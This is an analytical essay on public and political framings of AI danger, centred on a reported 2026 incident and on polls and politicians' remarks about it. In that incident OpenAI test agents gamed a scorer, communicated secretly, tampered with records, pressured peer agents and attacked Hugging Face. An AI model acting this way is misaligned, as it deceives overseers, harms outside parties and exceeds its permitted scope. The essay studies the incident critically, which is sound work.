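In July 2026, AI systems acted strategically against a real company. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, was testing its models' hacking ability with tens of thousands of AI agents, each of which was supposed to work alone. Many found a way to communicate, and about 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data.

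Two staff members of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety group, spent six days at OpenAI studying what the agents had done. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), traces the attack to tasks that OpenAI had unintentionally made impossible. Agents with these tasks looked for another way to get a passing score. They set up a message board, where roughly 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files.

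Within hours the agents worked out how to produce the answers the test required. But they wrongly believed that an automated scorer would read the record of their work and disqualify any improperly obtained answer, so they put most of their effort into fooling the scorer. They attacked Hugging Face hoping to find records of other runs that might show how the scoring worked. Wijk and colleagues conclude that the attack "seemed primarily motivated by understanding the implementation of the scorer", not by stealing answers.

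This motive is much closer to indifference than to hostility. In the toy formula, *G* is a passing score, and the interests of Hugging Face and its customers had almost no weight. According to Wijk and colleagues, the agents realised that the attack was out of scope and unethical, and joined anyway. A system can evidently recognise that an act is wrong and still give that little weight when choosing what to do.

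Other details fit the villain framing better. The agents communicated in secret, and one wrote, "OH MY GOD! There is a shared message board". At least 20 percent of the agents whose records the investigators examined showed a clear interest in tampering with those records. Some agents recruited others for experiments that would probably ruin the recruits' own chances of passing, and pressured them to go through with it. Agents also joined the attack partly out of a general inclination to help their "peers". Solidarity among machines has been part of the villain tradition since the robots of *R.U.R.*, but it is absent from the story of the paperclip maximiser, which has no peers. However, the agents were attacking an exam, and in every case of planned tampering that the investigators saw, their stated reason was to trick the automated scorer, not to deceive people.

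The careful judgement about motive could still be wrong. It relies heavily on what the agents wrote while working, which may leave out some of what drives a model's behaviour. Wijk and colleagues also had little time, and OpenAI could remove non-public information from their account, though they report that any important removals are noted.

### How "Skynet Day" got its name

*For some, so-called 'Skynet Day' came too close to sci-fi*, an Associated Press feature (Kellman and Bahr, 2026), appeared on 26 July 2026, a month before the investigators' report. It calls "Skynet Day" the new shorthand for 22 July, when AI "sent a chill around the world". The attack had petered out by 13 July, and people were reading about it on 22 July.

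Kellman and Bahr compare the moment to the alien queen in *Aliens* learning to use a lift, the velociraptors in *Jurassic Park* opening a door, and HAL reading the astronauts' lips. They describe films in which technology becomes "self-aware, strategic and highly problematic for humanity". The agents had certainly been strategic, but the comparisons are all with characters that go on to kill people, and the article gives no motive for the real attack. In late July, reporters didn't yet have the investigators' account of the motive.

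The feature is more cautious than its label. The full version on the website of WTOP, a Washington radio station, states that the Skynet of the films "is not at hand". Like skluug, it gives Skynet's motive as self-preservation, not hatred. But after bringing up the film, the article moves on to autonomous weapons. It describes Israeli targeting software, an American general's worry about a "Terminator conundrum" on the battlefield, and James Cameron's view that weaponised AI is the biggest danger. Obozintsev found the same link between *Terminator* and armed robots in older news stories. Here the link shifted a story about cheating on a test towards weapons, although the agents in July had none.

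Other outlets cut some of the feature's caution when they reprinted it. The original headline begins "For some, so-called", but The Vindicator, an Ohio newspaper, shortened it to *‘Skynet Day’* (2026). In Turkey, Hürriyet Daily News' *A rogue AI agent sparks Skynet fears* cut the summary of the films and the sentence saying that Skynet is not at hand, though it kept a later line saying that Skynet and its cyborgs remain fictional. Two reprints of one article can't show how often this happens, but it's easy to see why it would, because headlines usually don't have room to qualify a word like "Skynet".

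Other outlets also used the language of minds and aggression. When Hugging Face first disclosed the attack, nobody outside OpenAI knew whose agents were responsible or why they had done it, yet Rambler's headline, *Нейросеть вышла из-под контроля и совершила агрессивное действие*, means "Neural network went out of control and committed an aggressive act". The Week's *Rogue AI* (2026) carries the summary "OpenAI technology has a mind of its own". ModernityNews's *SKYNET* says in its headline that an AI agent "Goes Rogue and Launches CYBER ATTACK", and describes an escape from a "digital prison". But the same article mentions that the models had a "narrow goal" and says they went to Hugging Face to get answers for their test. That explanation differs slightly from the investigators' but also involves no malice, so the article contains most of an indifference story below its headline.

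Some writers rejected the villain reading. The White Rabbit Report's *The Hugging Face Incident* distinguishes "a machine wanting to rebel" from one that finds rebellion "a useful shortcut". It says there is no evidence that the agents developed consciousness, hatred, fear or a taste for world domination, and adds, "None of those things was required." Hawking and Russell had argued much the same before any such incident occurred. The essay compares the agents to workers locked in separate rooms to take a test, who pass notes through the walls and break into the building next door because they think the answers might be there. The workers are cheats, but nobody would suppose that they hate the neighbours. Writers may therefore be able to explain indifference in human-like language if they choose comparisons with people who do wrong without malice.

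Rejecting the villain framing didn't make people calmer. One of the investigators, writing in a personal capacity on the blog Planned Obsolescence, called the attack "a major warning shot" and said it might be the last. A reader of the post on the Effective Altruism Forum suggested that the problem might be simpler than it looked, since communicating, hiding information and influencing the evaluator may all help a system that tries very hard to finish a task. This is the indifference framing, which now had an actual example.

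Campaigners soon began using the attack, which is the real-life example in the message that Engagious recommended after its August focus groups. The message describes what the OpenAI model did without claiming that it hated or resented anyone, and the most human-like word in it is "deception". If the message persuades people, an account of the incident can be persuasive without giving the model a hostile motive, but nobody tested the message against a version that included one.

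### Did the incidents make people more worried?

Polls that use the same wording before and after an incident give the best evidence on concern, although other events between the polls may also affect the answers. *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (McClain and Park, 2026) reports on a question that the Pew Research Center has asked since 2021, about whether AI's growing use in daily life makes people more concerned than excited. YouGov has repeated questions about human extinction and AI's effects on society, and asked the question about society again in a survey of 1,099 adults (YouGov, 2026). It also asked about the speed of AI's progress before and after the Hugging Face attack. The earlier result is in YouGov (2026), and YouGov collected the later one three to five days after "Skynet Day", apparently with the same wording.

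| Share of Americans who say | Before | After | Incident in between |
|---|---|---|---|
| They are more concerned than excited about AI | 38% (2022) | 52% (2023) | Sydney |
| They are concerned that AI will end the human race | 37% (March 2025) | 43% (June 2025) | Blackmail tests |
| AI's effects on society will be negative | 47% (June 2025) | 46% (April 2026) | MechaHitler |
| AI is advancing too quickly | 65% (29 May–1 June 2026) | 63% (25–27 July 2026) | Hugging Face |

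Pew's measure of public concern about AI rose most in 2023, the year of the Sydney incident. Millions of people also first used ChatGPT that year, and the leaders of AI companies signed a statement about extinction, so Sydney seems a small part of that year's events. If incidents drove concern, the more serious ones that followed should have raised it further. Instead, the share of people more concerned than excited stayed between 50 and 52 percent through June 2026, when Pew last asked. The question could have missed a change because it records only whether concern outweighs excitement, so someone whose concern went from mild to severe would give the same answer both times.

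The rise in fear of extinction in 2025 fits the hypothesis better, because it came in the months when Anthropic published its tests. The June poll had a margin of error of about 4 points. If the March poll's was similar, chance alone could produce a gap of

$$\sqrt{4^2 + 4^2} \approx 5.7$$

points, so the rise of 6 only just stands out. People were also becoming gloomier about AI generally. The share who expected AI to harm society had already risen from 34 to 40 percent between December 2024 and March 2025, before anyone had read about the blackmail. From March to June the share who were very concerned about deepfakes rose by 5 points, as did the shares who were very concerned about dependence on technology, lost creativity and less contact with other people. News of a blackmailing machine should have affected fear of AI itself more than worry about people meeting less often.

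Earlier results make the rise look less impressive still:

| When YouGov asked | Very or somewhat concerned that AI will end the human race |
|---|---|
| April 2023 | 46% |
| November 2023 | 43% |
| November–December 2024 | 36% |
| March 2025 | 37% |
| June 2025 | 43% |

The first figure comes from a YouGov poll of 20,810 adults, taken two months after Sydney and weeks after a widely reported open letter called for a pause in AI development. Concern had fallen slightly by November, when YouGov (2023) polled again, and MarketingProfs reports the low point a year later. The fear of early 2023 therefore faded, and the blackmail tests at most returned concern to its late-2023 level. Any alarm from 2026 could fade too.

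The comparison around the Hugging Face attack is the closest in time, and it shows no rise. With the July poll's margin of 3.3 points, and a similar one for the earlier poll, the true change was probably between a fall of 7 points and a rise of 3. That excludes a large jump in the first week but not a slower change, since many people may not have heard about the attack yet. A story about hacking may also affect other answers more than "too quickly". Republicans moved from 66 to 56 percent and independents from 59 to 65, but these groups are small enough for large swings to occur by chance.

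The apparent trend in these polls depends on which ones are compared. In early May, YouGov (2026) found that 71 percent of Americans thought AI was moving too fast, compared with 63 percent in YouGov's July poll. This drop isn't good evidence that the attack reassured people, because nearly everyone in May picked one of three speeds, while about one in ten in July chose none of them, presumably because they could say they weren't sure. Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly*, from February, also reported 63 percent with "not sure" as an option. In October, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reported an Associated Press-NORC poll in which 64 percent chose "too fast" and nearly everyone again picked a speed. The pollsters differ, so the fall from 71 to 64 percent doesn't show that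 people relaxed, but it does make a large rise over the summer harder to believe.

Anger has risen more clearly. Rutgers University's *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* reports that 30 percent of Americans were angry about AI in August 2026, up from 19 percent in late 2024. The later survey came after the attack, but the earlier one came before all the other incidents of 2025 and 2026 and much of the recent anxiety about jobs, so the increase may have other causes. People may also be angry at companies rather than at AI itself, since anger is an odd response to a machine that nobody believes has a mind.

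Better comparisons may become possible if two pollsters repeat their questions, because their existing results would serve as baselines. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) covers two surveys that share many questions, and the second survey ended on 19 July, three days before "Skynet Day". The AI Policy Institute (2026) surveyed 1,007 likely voters on 10 and 11 June.

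### Jobs, resignations and executives' warnings

Even where concern did rise, worry about jobs is the most obvious alternative to incidents as an explanation. In Pew's surveys, the share of Americans who expect AI to reduce the number of jobs over the next 20 years rose from 64 percent in 2024 to 71 percent in June 2026. Among adults under 30, that share rose from 61 to 73 percent, and the share who were more concerned than excited about AI rose from 39 to 55 percent. Gallup also found that attitudes to AI cooled in 2026, especially among young adults, who became more sceptical about, among other things, its effect on jobs. News of a blackmail test or a hack reaches all ages, so it doesn't easily explain a change concentrated among the young.

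Expected job losses don't fully explain the changes in concern either. Among people aged 50 to 64, the share expecting job losses rose slightly, from 69 to 72 percent, but the share who were more concerned than excited fell from 56 to 47 percent. Perhaps they had got used to AI or begun to find it useful. Pew's overall figure for concern hardly changed between 2024 and 2026 because this decline offset the rise among young people.

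In September 2026, a researcher at Anthropic publicly resigned over the danger that AI could wipe out humanity, and his colleague Evan Hubinger put the chance of that within a decade at more than 10 percent. Leaders of AI companies also called for a slowdown. According to The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough*, a Reuters/Ipsos poll that ended on 20 September found that 69 percent of Americans had followed the news about these calls. Thirty-nine percent thought AI was having a negative impact on society, up from 36 percent in August and the highest share since Reuters/Ipsos began asking in March.

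Both polls were taken after the July attack on Hugging Face, so the 3-point rise between them fits the September warnings better than the attack. The rise could also easily be due to chance if the August poll was about as large as the September one, which had 1,277 respondents.

Other September polls found widespread fear but had no earlier results for comparison. Landymore (2026), in *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI*, describes a Politico poll in which most Americans believed that AI could destroy humanity, and presents this as the public accepting what AI leaders had been saying. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found 73 percent concerned about a potential threat to human survival, far above YouGov's 43 percent in June 2025. Some of the difference may be real, but Quinnipiac's "potential threat" is easier to be concerned about than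 YouGov's "the end of the human race".

The wording matters just as much when a poll asks how likely extinction is. Jain reports in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* that 27 percent of registered voters thought extinction from AI was likely in a poll that ended on 3 June 2026. Only 6 percent named AI as one of their two most important issues. People can be concerned about a threat they consider unlikely, so the difference between this 27 percent and Quinnipiac's 73 percent does not show that fear nearly tripled over the summer.

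The attack could have helped prompt the executives' warnings or made people readier to believe them. In that case, it would have affected opinion through the warnings and not through anything people had read about the agents. A poll from late August could have helped separate the effects of the attack and the warnings if it had repeated a question from before the attack and asked people whether they had heard of the attack. Even then, greater concern would show only that people thought AI was more dangerous, not what they thought its motive was.

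### Friends, thieves and the Terminator

What people compare AI to can help show whether they think it is hostile. For *From tools to thieves*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) asked 12,933 Americans to complete the sentence "AI is like", surveying about 1,000 people a month in twelve of the months between May 2023 and August 2024. They sorted most of the 11,790 usable answers into twenty groups. The most common were tools (10 percent), brains (10 percent) and search engines (9 percent).

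Cheng and colleagues measured how human-like each comparison was with a language model that estimated which pronoun would fit. The score for a sentence is

$$A = \log \frac{P(\text{he or she})}{P(\text{it})}$$

and the comparison counts as human-like if *A* is above zero. "AI is a teacher" passes, because "he is a teacher" is a likelier sentence than "it is a teacher". The researchers scored warmth by how close the wording was to friendly or unfriendly words.

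The share of human-like comparisons rose by 34 percent over the period, and average warmth rose by 41 percent. People increasingly compared AI to a teacher, a friend or an assistant, and less often to a computer. Fluent chatbots apparently made AI seem more like a person, but usually a helpful one, which is evidence against the idea that machines that talk like people automatically come to seem like villains.

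Some people did compare AI to the *Terminator*. Cheng and colleagues put these answers in a group of robot comparisons that made up 8 percent of the total and grew over time. But the group also includes harmless robots, such as one that "tries to think", and the Terminators aren't counted separately, so its growth doesn't show that villain comparisons became more common. Of the twenty groups, only "thief" was cold on average. It made up 0.5 percent of answers, and the people who gave it were mostly complaining about plagiarism and lost jobs. The group closest to loss of control, which compares AI to a living thing that might grow beyond human reach, made up 2 percent and showed no significant trend. No group describes an indifferent optimiser. The nearest may be the genie, at 4 percent, but people seem to have chosen it more for its magic than for its habit of granting wishes too literally.

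The automatic warmth scoring is rough. It rated "Shoddy thief" and "It grinds my gears" as warm, and a "forever friend" who can't get up and leave as cold, which is at least arguable. The survey question was also about how AI works, so someone who fears AI might still describe it as a search engine. And the answers stop in August 2024, before the blackmail tests, MechaHitler and Hugging Face. They can show that the first eighteen months of popular chatbots didn't make most people describe AI as a villain, but they can't show what effect "Skynet Day" had. Putting the same question to a similar sample today would be a cheap way to find out.

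The polls of September and October 2026 come close to asking about control and hostility, but none separates the two concerns. In the Associated Press-NORC poll, about 8 in 10 Americans thought it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control. People could give that answer because they expect to lose control, or simply because control sounds sensible. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* reports a survey of 2,051 adults from 16 to 18 September in which most worried that AI models "will act on their own to harm people". On a strict reading, this describes hostile intent. But someone picturing Skynet and someone who had read the METR report and pictured agents harming a company to pass a test could both reasonably answer yes.

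In the same survey, even more people worried that others would use AI to do harm. Quinnipiac's poll produced the same ranking two months after "Skynet Day". Brian O'Neill, a computer scientist at Quinnipiac, said Americans were "much more worried about AI being used by people to do harm to others" than about AI itself threatening humans.

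## How do politicians and officials use the two pictures?

Within a few days in September 2026, three leading Republican politicians in the United States talked about AI using images from science fiction about creations that turn on people. Senator John Kennedy, the only one of the three asking for a law, mentioned the Terminator to argue that AI companies should have to build an off switch. President Trump ridiculed the idea of robots marching into cities. Vice President JD Vance told AI companies that if they were building Frankenstein, they should stop.

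Piper thinks such images make people dismiss the danger, while Yglesias thinks they help people take it seriously. Politicians use them both to dismiss the danger and to urge people to take it seriously. An image might also shape which remedy a politician prefers, though there is less evidence of that.

### A film at Camp David

The best-known example of a film villain apparently moving a president to act is President Biden's executive order on AI, signed on 30 October 2023, which among other things required leading developers to share safety test results with the government. According to an Associated Press report carried by Fortune (2023), Biden had watched *Mission: Impossible – Dead Reckoning Part One* one weekend at Camp David. Its villain is "the Entity", a sentient rogue AI that sinks a submarine and kills the crew in the opening minutes. Bruce Reed, the deputy chief of staff, who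 watched the film with Biden, said that if the president hadn't already been concerned about AI, he "saw plenty more to worry about".

Two days later another article in Fortune (2023) claimed that the film "helped inspire" Biden to sign the order. Its evidence was the same remark by Reed, which doesn't go that far, since Reed was saying that Biden was already worried before he saw the film. IT Brew's *Biden White House issues executive order on AI* (2023) adds that Biden's concern had been building for months, and that voice cloning and AI-generated images of himself particularly bothered him. The order also covered privacy, jobs and consumer issues, which have little to do with the film's plot. The film may have made Biden more worried, but nothing Reed said suggests that the order would have looked different without it.

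The story still counts somewhat against Piper's view. According to his aide Reed, Biden took the danger more seriously after watching an action film in which a sentient machine kills people. But Biden was only one viewer, he was already worried, and Reed was describing the president's state of mind to a reporter on behalf of the White House.

### Terminators at the Pentagon

Officials can also use a film villain as a reason to build more AI. In 2016 General Paul Selva, then vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, spoke of the "Terminator conundrum". He wondered how anyone would know what was in the mind of a machine that could kill, and what adversaries would do with the technology. Robert Work, then deputy secretary of defense, asked how the United States would respond "if our competitors go to Terminators" and those machines make decisions faster, even if the decisions are bad.

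Reynolds (2023) discusses both remarks in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*. In Work's question, the enemy is the country that owns the Terminators, and the machines might be obedient. Critch and Tsimerman would classify a war fought with such machines under states rather than AI. So a politician can say "Terminator" without claiming anything about a machine's motives, and it is risky to count mentions of the film as examples of the villain framing.

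Reynolds worries that this language encourages people to think that faster military development will make them safer, since no side wants to be the one without such weapons. It also distracts from less dramatic uses of AI that already affect who lives and dies, such as processing the data behind targeting decisions. Gebru and Bender make much the same complaint about talk of extinction. Yglesias also thought the films taught a lesson about military rivalry, but he saw the rivalry as a source of danger, whereas Work's question implies that it is a reason to keep up.

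Other defence officials have found science fiction unhelpful because it makes AI seem unreal. Lieutenant General John Shanahan told Congress that people who hadn't seen military AI working didn't believe in it and had to be convinced it was "real and not just science fiction". A national security commission similarly argued in its 2021 report that AI would not stay in "the realm of science fiction". Shanahan was promoting useful software, not warning of a catastrophe, so his testimony supports Piper only indirectly. But he had met the reaction she describes, in which people conclude that a technology they know from films doesn't exist.

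### The hoax and the marching robots

On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, urged AI companies to slow down. He warned that within six to twelve months a swarm of AI agents might be able to take control of the entire internet, according to Digi24's *Dacă-l construiești pe Frankenstein, oprește-te*, a Romanian summary of a *Guardian* report. Many people doubted this. Two days later, Trump responded to the warnings in six social media posts, according to Outlook India's *'Russia, Russia, Russia' Hoax*. In one, he called himself "the Hoax Buster" and ridiculed the fear that "Robots will be marching into our Cities" to wipe everyone out.

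Amodei's scenario has no robots. It describes software agents attacking the internet, which is harder to picture or laugh at than robots marching down a street. Truthout's *Describing Himself as a “Hoax Buster,” Trump Dismisses Legitimate AI Concerns* pointed out that the president chose science fiction imagery and ignored how AI is already used in warfare and surveillance. This looks like good evidence for people who want to stop using the Terminator image, because Trump ridiculed the villain picture and it was easy to ridicule.

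However, Trump's argument depended little on the robots. Stan (2026) reports in *"I am the Hoax Buster," Trump says of AI safety fears* that he asked when the leaders of an industry had ever called for regulation that would drive them into "oblivion and bankruptcy". He compared the warnings to the Russia investigation and his impeachments, and called AI and data centres the greatest engine of economic development in history. The New Republic's *Trump Tries to Push AI Conspiracy in Order to Protect His Agenda* adds that he had launched a $500 billion AI venture and bought millions of dollars' worth of shares in technology companies. None of these reasons depends on whether a dangerous machine would be hostile or indifferent, so Trump could have written nearly the same posts about paperclips if campaigners had spent the past decade talking only about those.

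Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House, explained the next day what Trump had meant by a hoax. "We've all seen this movie before," he told reporters, meaning a familiar sequence in which somebody creates a catastrophe, the media get "spun up" and everybody says that we'll all be dead in ten years. According to Johnson, Trump was saying that you're not all going to be dead in ten years. But Evan Hubinger had put the chance of that at more than 10 percent, which leaves a chance of up to 90 percent that Johnson is right. Johnson treated the probability as a prediction that everyone would die, and rejected it. Describing the machine's motive more carefully wouldn't have prevented this either.

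Jacob Coxon, the researcher whose resignation from Anthropic had set off much of the alarm, admitted that he found it very difficult to convey specific scenarios in which AI kills everyone, and said he needed to work on it. Critch and Tsimerman had noticed that policy debates keep coming back to the question "But how?" If the person giving the warning can't answer, listeners will probably draw on films they have seen.

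In the R Street Institute op-ed *Terminators aren’t coming for us yet, so chill over AI* (2026), Steven Greenhut argues against regulation but concedes more about the danger than its title suggests. He describes unsettling conversations with an AI agent that flattered him, turned harsh when he asked it to stop, and then refused to accept his correction about a book he had written. He also cites a British group's count of 1,664 "loss of control" incidents in 2026, which he compares to a scene from *Terminator* just before Skynet becomes self-aware. His case for staying calm is that governments are bad at managing technology. He argues that legislators struggle to improve the computers at the Department of Motor Vehicles, so he sees no way for them to control systems that even their creators don't understand.

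Greenhut also takes a policy lesson from the films. He writes that nobody could pull the plug because there wasn't a single plug to pull, and that a new system soon replaced the old one. Both details come from later sequels, not the 1984 film he links to. Yglesias drew a similar conclusion about inevitability and wanted people to worry more. Greenhut is harder for a campaigner to win over than Trump, because convincing him that the danger is more plausible might not change his opinion on policy.

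### What Vance meant by Frankenstein

Vance's remark got more attention than Greenhut's, and it is easier to misread. The headline of CBN News' *AI Tells Future Self to Break Free from Humans* (2026) also includes the words "JD Vance Warns of 'Frankenstein'". Someone who read only the headline would think the vice president feared a machine rebellion.

NDTV's *Don't Build Frankenstein And Then Ask For Regulation* quotes Vance at length from the *All-In* podcast. He asked why people at the frontier of AI were announcing that they had built Frankenstein and then proposing "a one-world governance structure" as the solution. "If you're building Frankenstein, stop," he said, adding that if it was too late for that, they should build defences against it. He was addressing the companies and complaining that they were asking the government to deal with a problem they had created.

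As an example of the Frankenstein monster, he said that Anthropic's newest models had produced a "cyber hacking tool", while companies desperate for the means to defend themselves against it were being denied access. The monster here is a powerful tool that criminals could use. It doesn't hate anyone or pursue a goal of its own. The obvious remedy for a hacking tool like this is to give its likely victims some protection.

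Vance had addressed the hostile version separately, in a *New York Post* interview on 14 September that *Vance pune capăt nebuniei cu „AI care va distruge omenirea”* (Arvinte, 2026) relays in Romanian. He said he saw no evidence for the kind of Skynet ending seen in the *Terminator* films. He was much more worried about a slow loss of privacy than about robots taking over and killing people. He also suspected that companies asking for regulation wanted protection from antitrust law.

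Vance returned to the subject on NBC News on 2 October. According to Vedomosti's *Вэнс сравнил попытки регулировать ИИ с мерами во время пандемии COVID-19* (2026), he said that the risks of AI were real but that the mood reminded him of the panic over Covid. He thought developers should bear responsibility and feared that too much regulation might shield them from it.

These statements suggest that Vance used "Frankenstein" mainly to assign blame. In Mary Shelley's novel, Frankenstein is the scientist, and his creature turns violent after he abandons it. Vance used the name for the creature, as most people do, but he kept the novel's idea that the maker is responsible for it.

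Digi24 saw a break with Trump in Vance's willingness to consider that the risk might be real. His interview with NBC supports this. Galbraith (2026), in *Vance's "Frankenstein" AI defense is a blueprint for 2028*, is less impressed and calls it a "half-skeptical act". On policy there was indeed little between the two men, since both rejected calls for tighter government controls. (Vance's views aren't easy to pin down. On 2 September, according to Lotz (2026), in *Vance sees some "spiritual dark energy" around AI*, he had found something darker than a hacking tool.)

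Critics of both framings also blame the companies. Truthout quotes Evan Greer of the digital rights group Fight for the Future, who said that the AI industry couldn't be trusted to regulate itself and demanded strict rules to hold companies accountable. Vance would also blame the companies, but for him that is the reason not to regulate.

### Kennedy's off switch

Kennedy, the politician who asked for a law, also used the Terminator most literally. His AI Emergency Button Act would require companies that sell advanced AI models in the United States to include a "kill switch". In an interview on 15 September, quoted in RedState's *Senate Bill to Stop an AI 'Terminator' Throttled* (2026), he said the bill applied to products that could become "an independent species, like the 'Terminator'". Anews' *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026) reports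 his more sober warning that recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps to build better AI, could in the worst case let a model operate beyond effective human control.

So Kennedy described the danger in two ways and proposed the same switch for both. In the second description, he did not explain why the machine would be out of control. In the toy formula, a machine can be beyond anyone's control whether *w*, the weight it gives to human welfare, is negative, zero or positive. Even a well-meaning machine is out of control if nobody can switch it off. The phrase "loss of control" is therefore useful in official documents, because people who disagree about a machine's goals can still agree that someone should be able to stop it. Microsoft's "humanist AI code of conduct", published on the day of Trump's posts, takes the same approach. Outlook India reports that under the code, AI systems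 should stay within human control and "subordinate to humanity", although "subordinate" slightly suggests a machine that could resent its position.

If the villain picture guided people towards a particular remedy, the people who use it should want similar things. They don't:

| Speaker | Image | What the speaker wanted |
|---|---|---|
| Work, 2016 | A rival country's Terminators | An answer to faster enemy weapons |
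| Kennedy, 2026 | A new species like the Terminator | An off switch, with companies in charge of it |
| Trump, 2026 | Marching robots, as a hoax | No slowdown |
| Vance, 2026 | Frankenstein | Companies to stop or supply defences |
| Greenhut, 2026 | Skynet | No new regulation |
| Kristian Hammond, computer scientist, 2026 | Skynet | No AI control over dangerous things |

Hammond is the only one who draws the conclusion that skluug's commenters feared. He told Golding, in *La apuesta de Trump por la IA inquieta a estadounidenses*, that we could avoid problems like Skynet by not giving such systems control of anything that could hurt people if it went wrong. This is sensible advice about missiles, but it would be less useful against Amodei's swarm, which would take control of things that nobody had given it.

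The others mostly seem to have fitted the image to opinions they already held. Kennedy stressed that his bill "doesn't put government in charge in any way", Greenhut thinks governments are incompetent, and Vance distrusts companies that ask to be regulated. The table can't settle the question, though, because reporters pick out colourful remarks, and a senator who spoke drily about badly specified objectives would be much less likely to appear in it. None of these speakers described a machine that was simply indifferent, so the table also has no remedies for an indifferent machine to compare with those for a villain.

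The picture ought to matter more for the details. An off switch prevents a disaster only if somebody notices the problem in time and the switch then works:

$$P(\text{prevented}) = P(\text{noticed in time}) \times P(\text{switch works} \mid \text{noticed in time})$$

Suppose, for illustration, that the switch works 90 percent of the time. If a machine is hostile and makes threats, its operators have a 90 percent chance of noticing the danger in time. That chance falls to 30 percent if the machine is indifferent, because it does its job well while taking what it needs on the side.

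| Machine | Noticed in time | Switch works | Disaster prevented |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hostile and open about it | 90% | 90% | 81% |
| Indifferent and busy | 30% | 90% | 27% |

Someone who pictures the first machine will think the switch nearly solves the problem, while someone who pictures the second will also want monitoring. Kennedy said companies should be able to shut a system down "as soon as you discover" what it has become, which leaves open how they would discover it. Digi24 mentions an independent researcher's claim that OpenAI's agents had started probing Hugging Face for weaknesses almost two months before the July attack. If that is right, a switch alone would have been useless for those two months.

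A capable machine might also interfere with the switch, as Omohundro's chess robot and Skynet would. The *Terminator* films are therefore a good argument for testing the switch before anyone needs it, but neither Kennedy nor his opponents seem to have used them to argue for testing.

According to Anews, Kennedy's main opponent, Senator Rand Paul, worried that an open-ended rule would catch search engines and medical software, and asked whether doctors would have to build a kill switch into "drug prescription analysis". He proposed a bipartisan committee to study the risks of superintelligent AI, which Kennedy rejected as another delay. Fox News' *Rand Paul clashes with fellow Republican over AI ‘kill switch’* (2026) presented the dispute under a headline about the Senate's "Terminator" fears, but the two senators were disagreeing about which products the rule should cover and how soon, and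 Paul didn't argue that the Terminator was silly. The film image probably hurt Kennedy on the question of which products to cover, because a company could hardly find out whether its product might become a new species, whereas it could check whether the product met some definition of an advanced model.

### What state legislators clicked on

Public remarks don't show what persuades politicians. The most direct evidence of that comes from a field experiment, which tests people during their normal work rather than in a survey. In *Narratives and Expert Information in Agenda-setting*, Schiff and Schiff (2023) worked with an AI think tank to email more than 7,300 US state legislative offices about AI policy.

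The researchers sent out six versions of the email at random. Some told a story, some gave expert information with a fact sheet, and the control version only described the think tank. Each also emphasised either technological competition or ethics. Two of the topics were growing competition between the United States and China, and the wrongful arrest of Robert Williams because of a facial recognition error (Schiff and Schiff, 2024, *In shaping AI policy, stories about social impacts are just as important*). The researchers then recorded who clicked on the links and who registered for or attended a webinar in December 2021.

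Emails with stories raised engagement by 34 percent compared with the control email, and emails with expert information raised it by 28 percent. Schiff and Schiff conclude that stories work as well as expertise, even on a technical subject. Legislators in both parties engaged with ethics as much as with economics. Offices in states with well-staffed, full-time legislatures responded more, as did those in states with little experience of AI policy.

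These are relative increases, so the difference in actual responses depends on how many offices responded to the control email. Suppose that 10 percent did and that each strategy went to a third of the offices, or about 2,430:

| Email | Share responding | Offices |
|---|---|---|
| Background only | 10.0% | 243 |
| Expert information | 12.8% | 311 |
| Story | 13.4% | 326 |

On these invented figures, the story leads by 15 offices. The 95 percent interval for the difference between the last two rows would run from about −1.3 to +2.5 percentage points, so the experiment could easily have missed a modest advantage for either one. It does give decent evidence that a substantial message about AI gets more attention than a think tank's description of itself.

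This result tells us less about the villain and indifference framings, because neither story had a dangerous machine in it. The story of Williams's arrest is close to the version of the invoice story that focuses on the managers, since a faulty system did harm because people relied on it. A click also shows only interest, and in a legislative office the person clicking may be an assistant. But the result does weaken one assumption behind the argument about *Terminator*. Mauricio expected that a warning that sounded like a story might put off policy staff, who are practical people. Stories as such didn't put off these offices, at least, though a story about a real arrest is very different from one about Skynet.

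The public may also influence politicians, whatever anyone emails them. Schiff, in *Framing contestation and public influence on policymakers*, compared how the public and federal policymakers talked about AI over time. In its simplest form, the method he used (vector autoregression) estimates

$$P_t = a + bP_{t-1} + cU_{t-1} + e_t$$

where *P* is policymakers' attention to a topic in one period, *U* is the public's attention and *e* is whatever the model doesn't explain. If *c* is clearly above zero, knowing what the public was talking about helps to predict what policymakers will talk about next, even after allowing for what they were talking about already.

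Schiff found that public attention to AI in general led policymakers' attention to it. The public had no special influence on policymakers' attention to ethics, and its influence appeared only when people discussed the economic side of AI. The method can't rule out that some event, such as a big product launch, reached the public before it reached policymakers. Still, the result fits the advice of Trippenbach and colleagues to begin with jobs. It gives less support to trying to influence Congress by improving the public's understanding of a machine's motives.

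### Eighty percent support and one objection

Golding reports 2026 surveys by the University of Maryland's Program for Public Consultation in which 80 percent of Americans favoured a federal agency to oversee new AI programs, recommend policy and enforce regulations, and 78 percent supported government controls on AI that makes critical decisions.

| Proposal | All | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|---|
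| A federal AI agency | 80% | 85% | 79% |
| Controls on AI that makes critical decisions | 78% | 82% | 78% |

Golding's headline connects Trump's approach to AI with Americans who fear a future like *Terminator*. The figures don't show that this fear explains the support for an agency. Someone could want one because they fear something like Skynet, worry about biased hiring software, or think every large industry should have a regulator.

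Kennedy's bill got nowhere all the same. On 16 September he asked the Senate for unanimous consent, a shortcut that allows a bill to advance quickly if no senator objects. Paul objected, and that was enough. The shortcut is very demanding. If each of 100 senators independently had a 99 percent chance of staying silent, a bill would still get through only 37 percent of the time, because

$$0.99^{100} \approx 0.37$$

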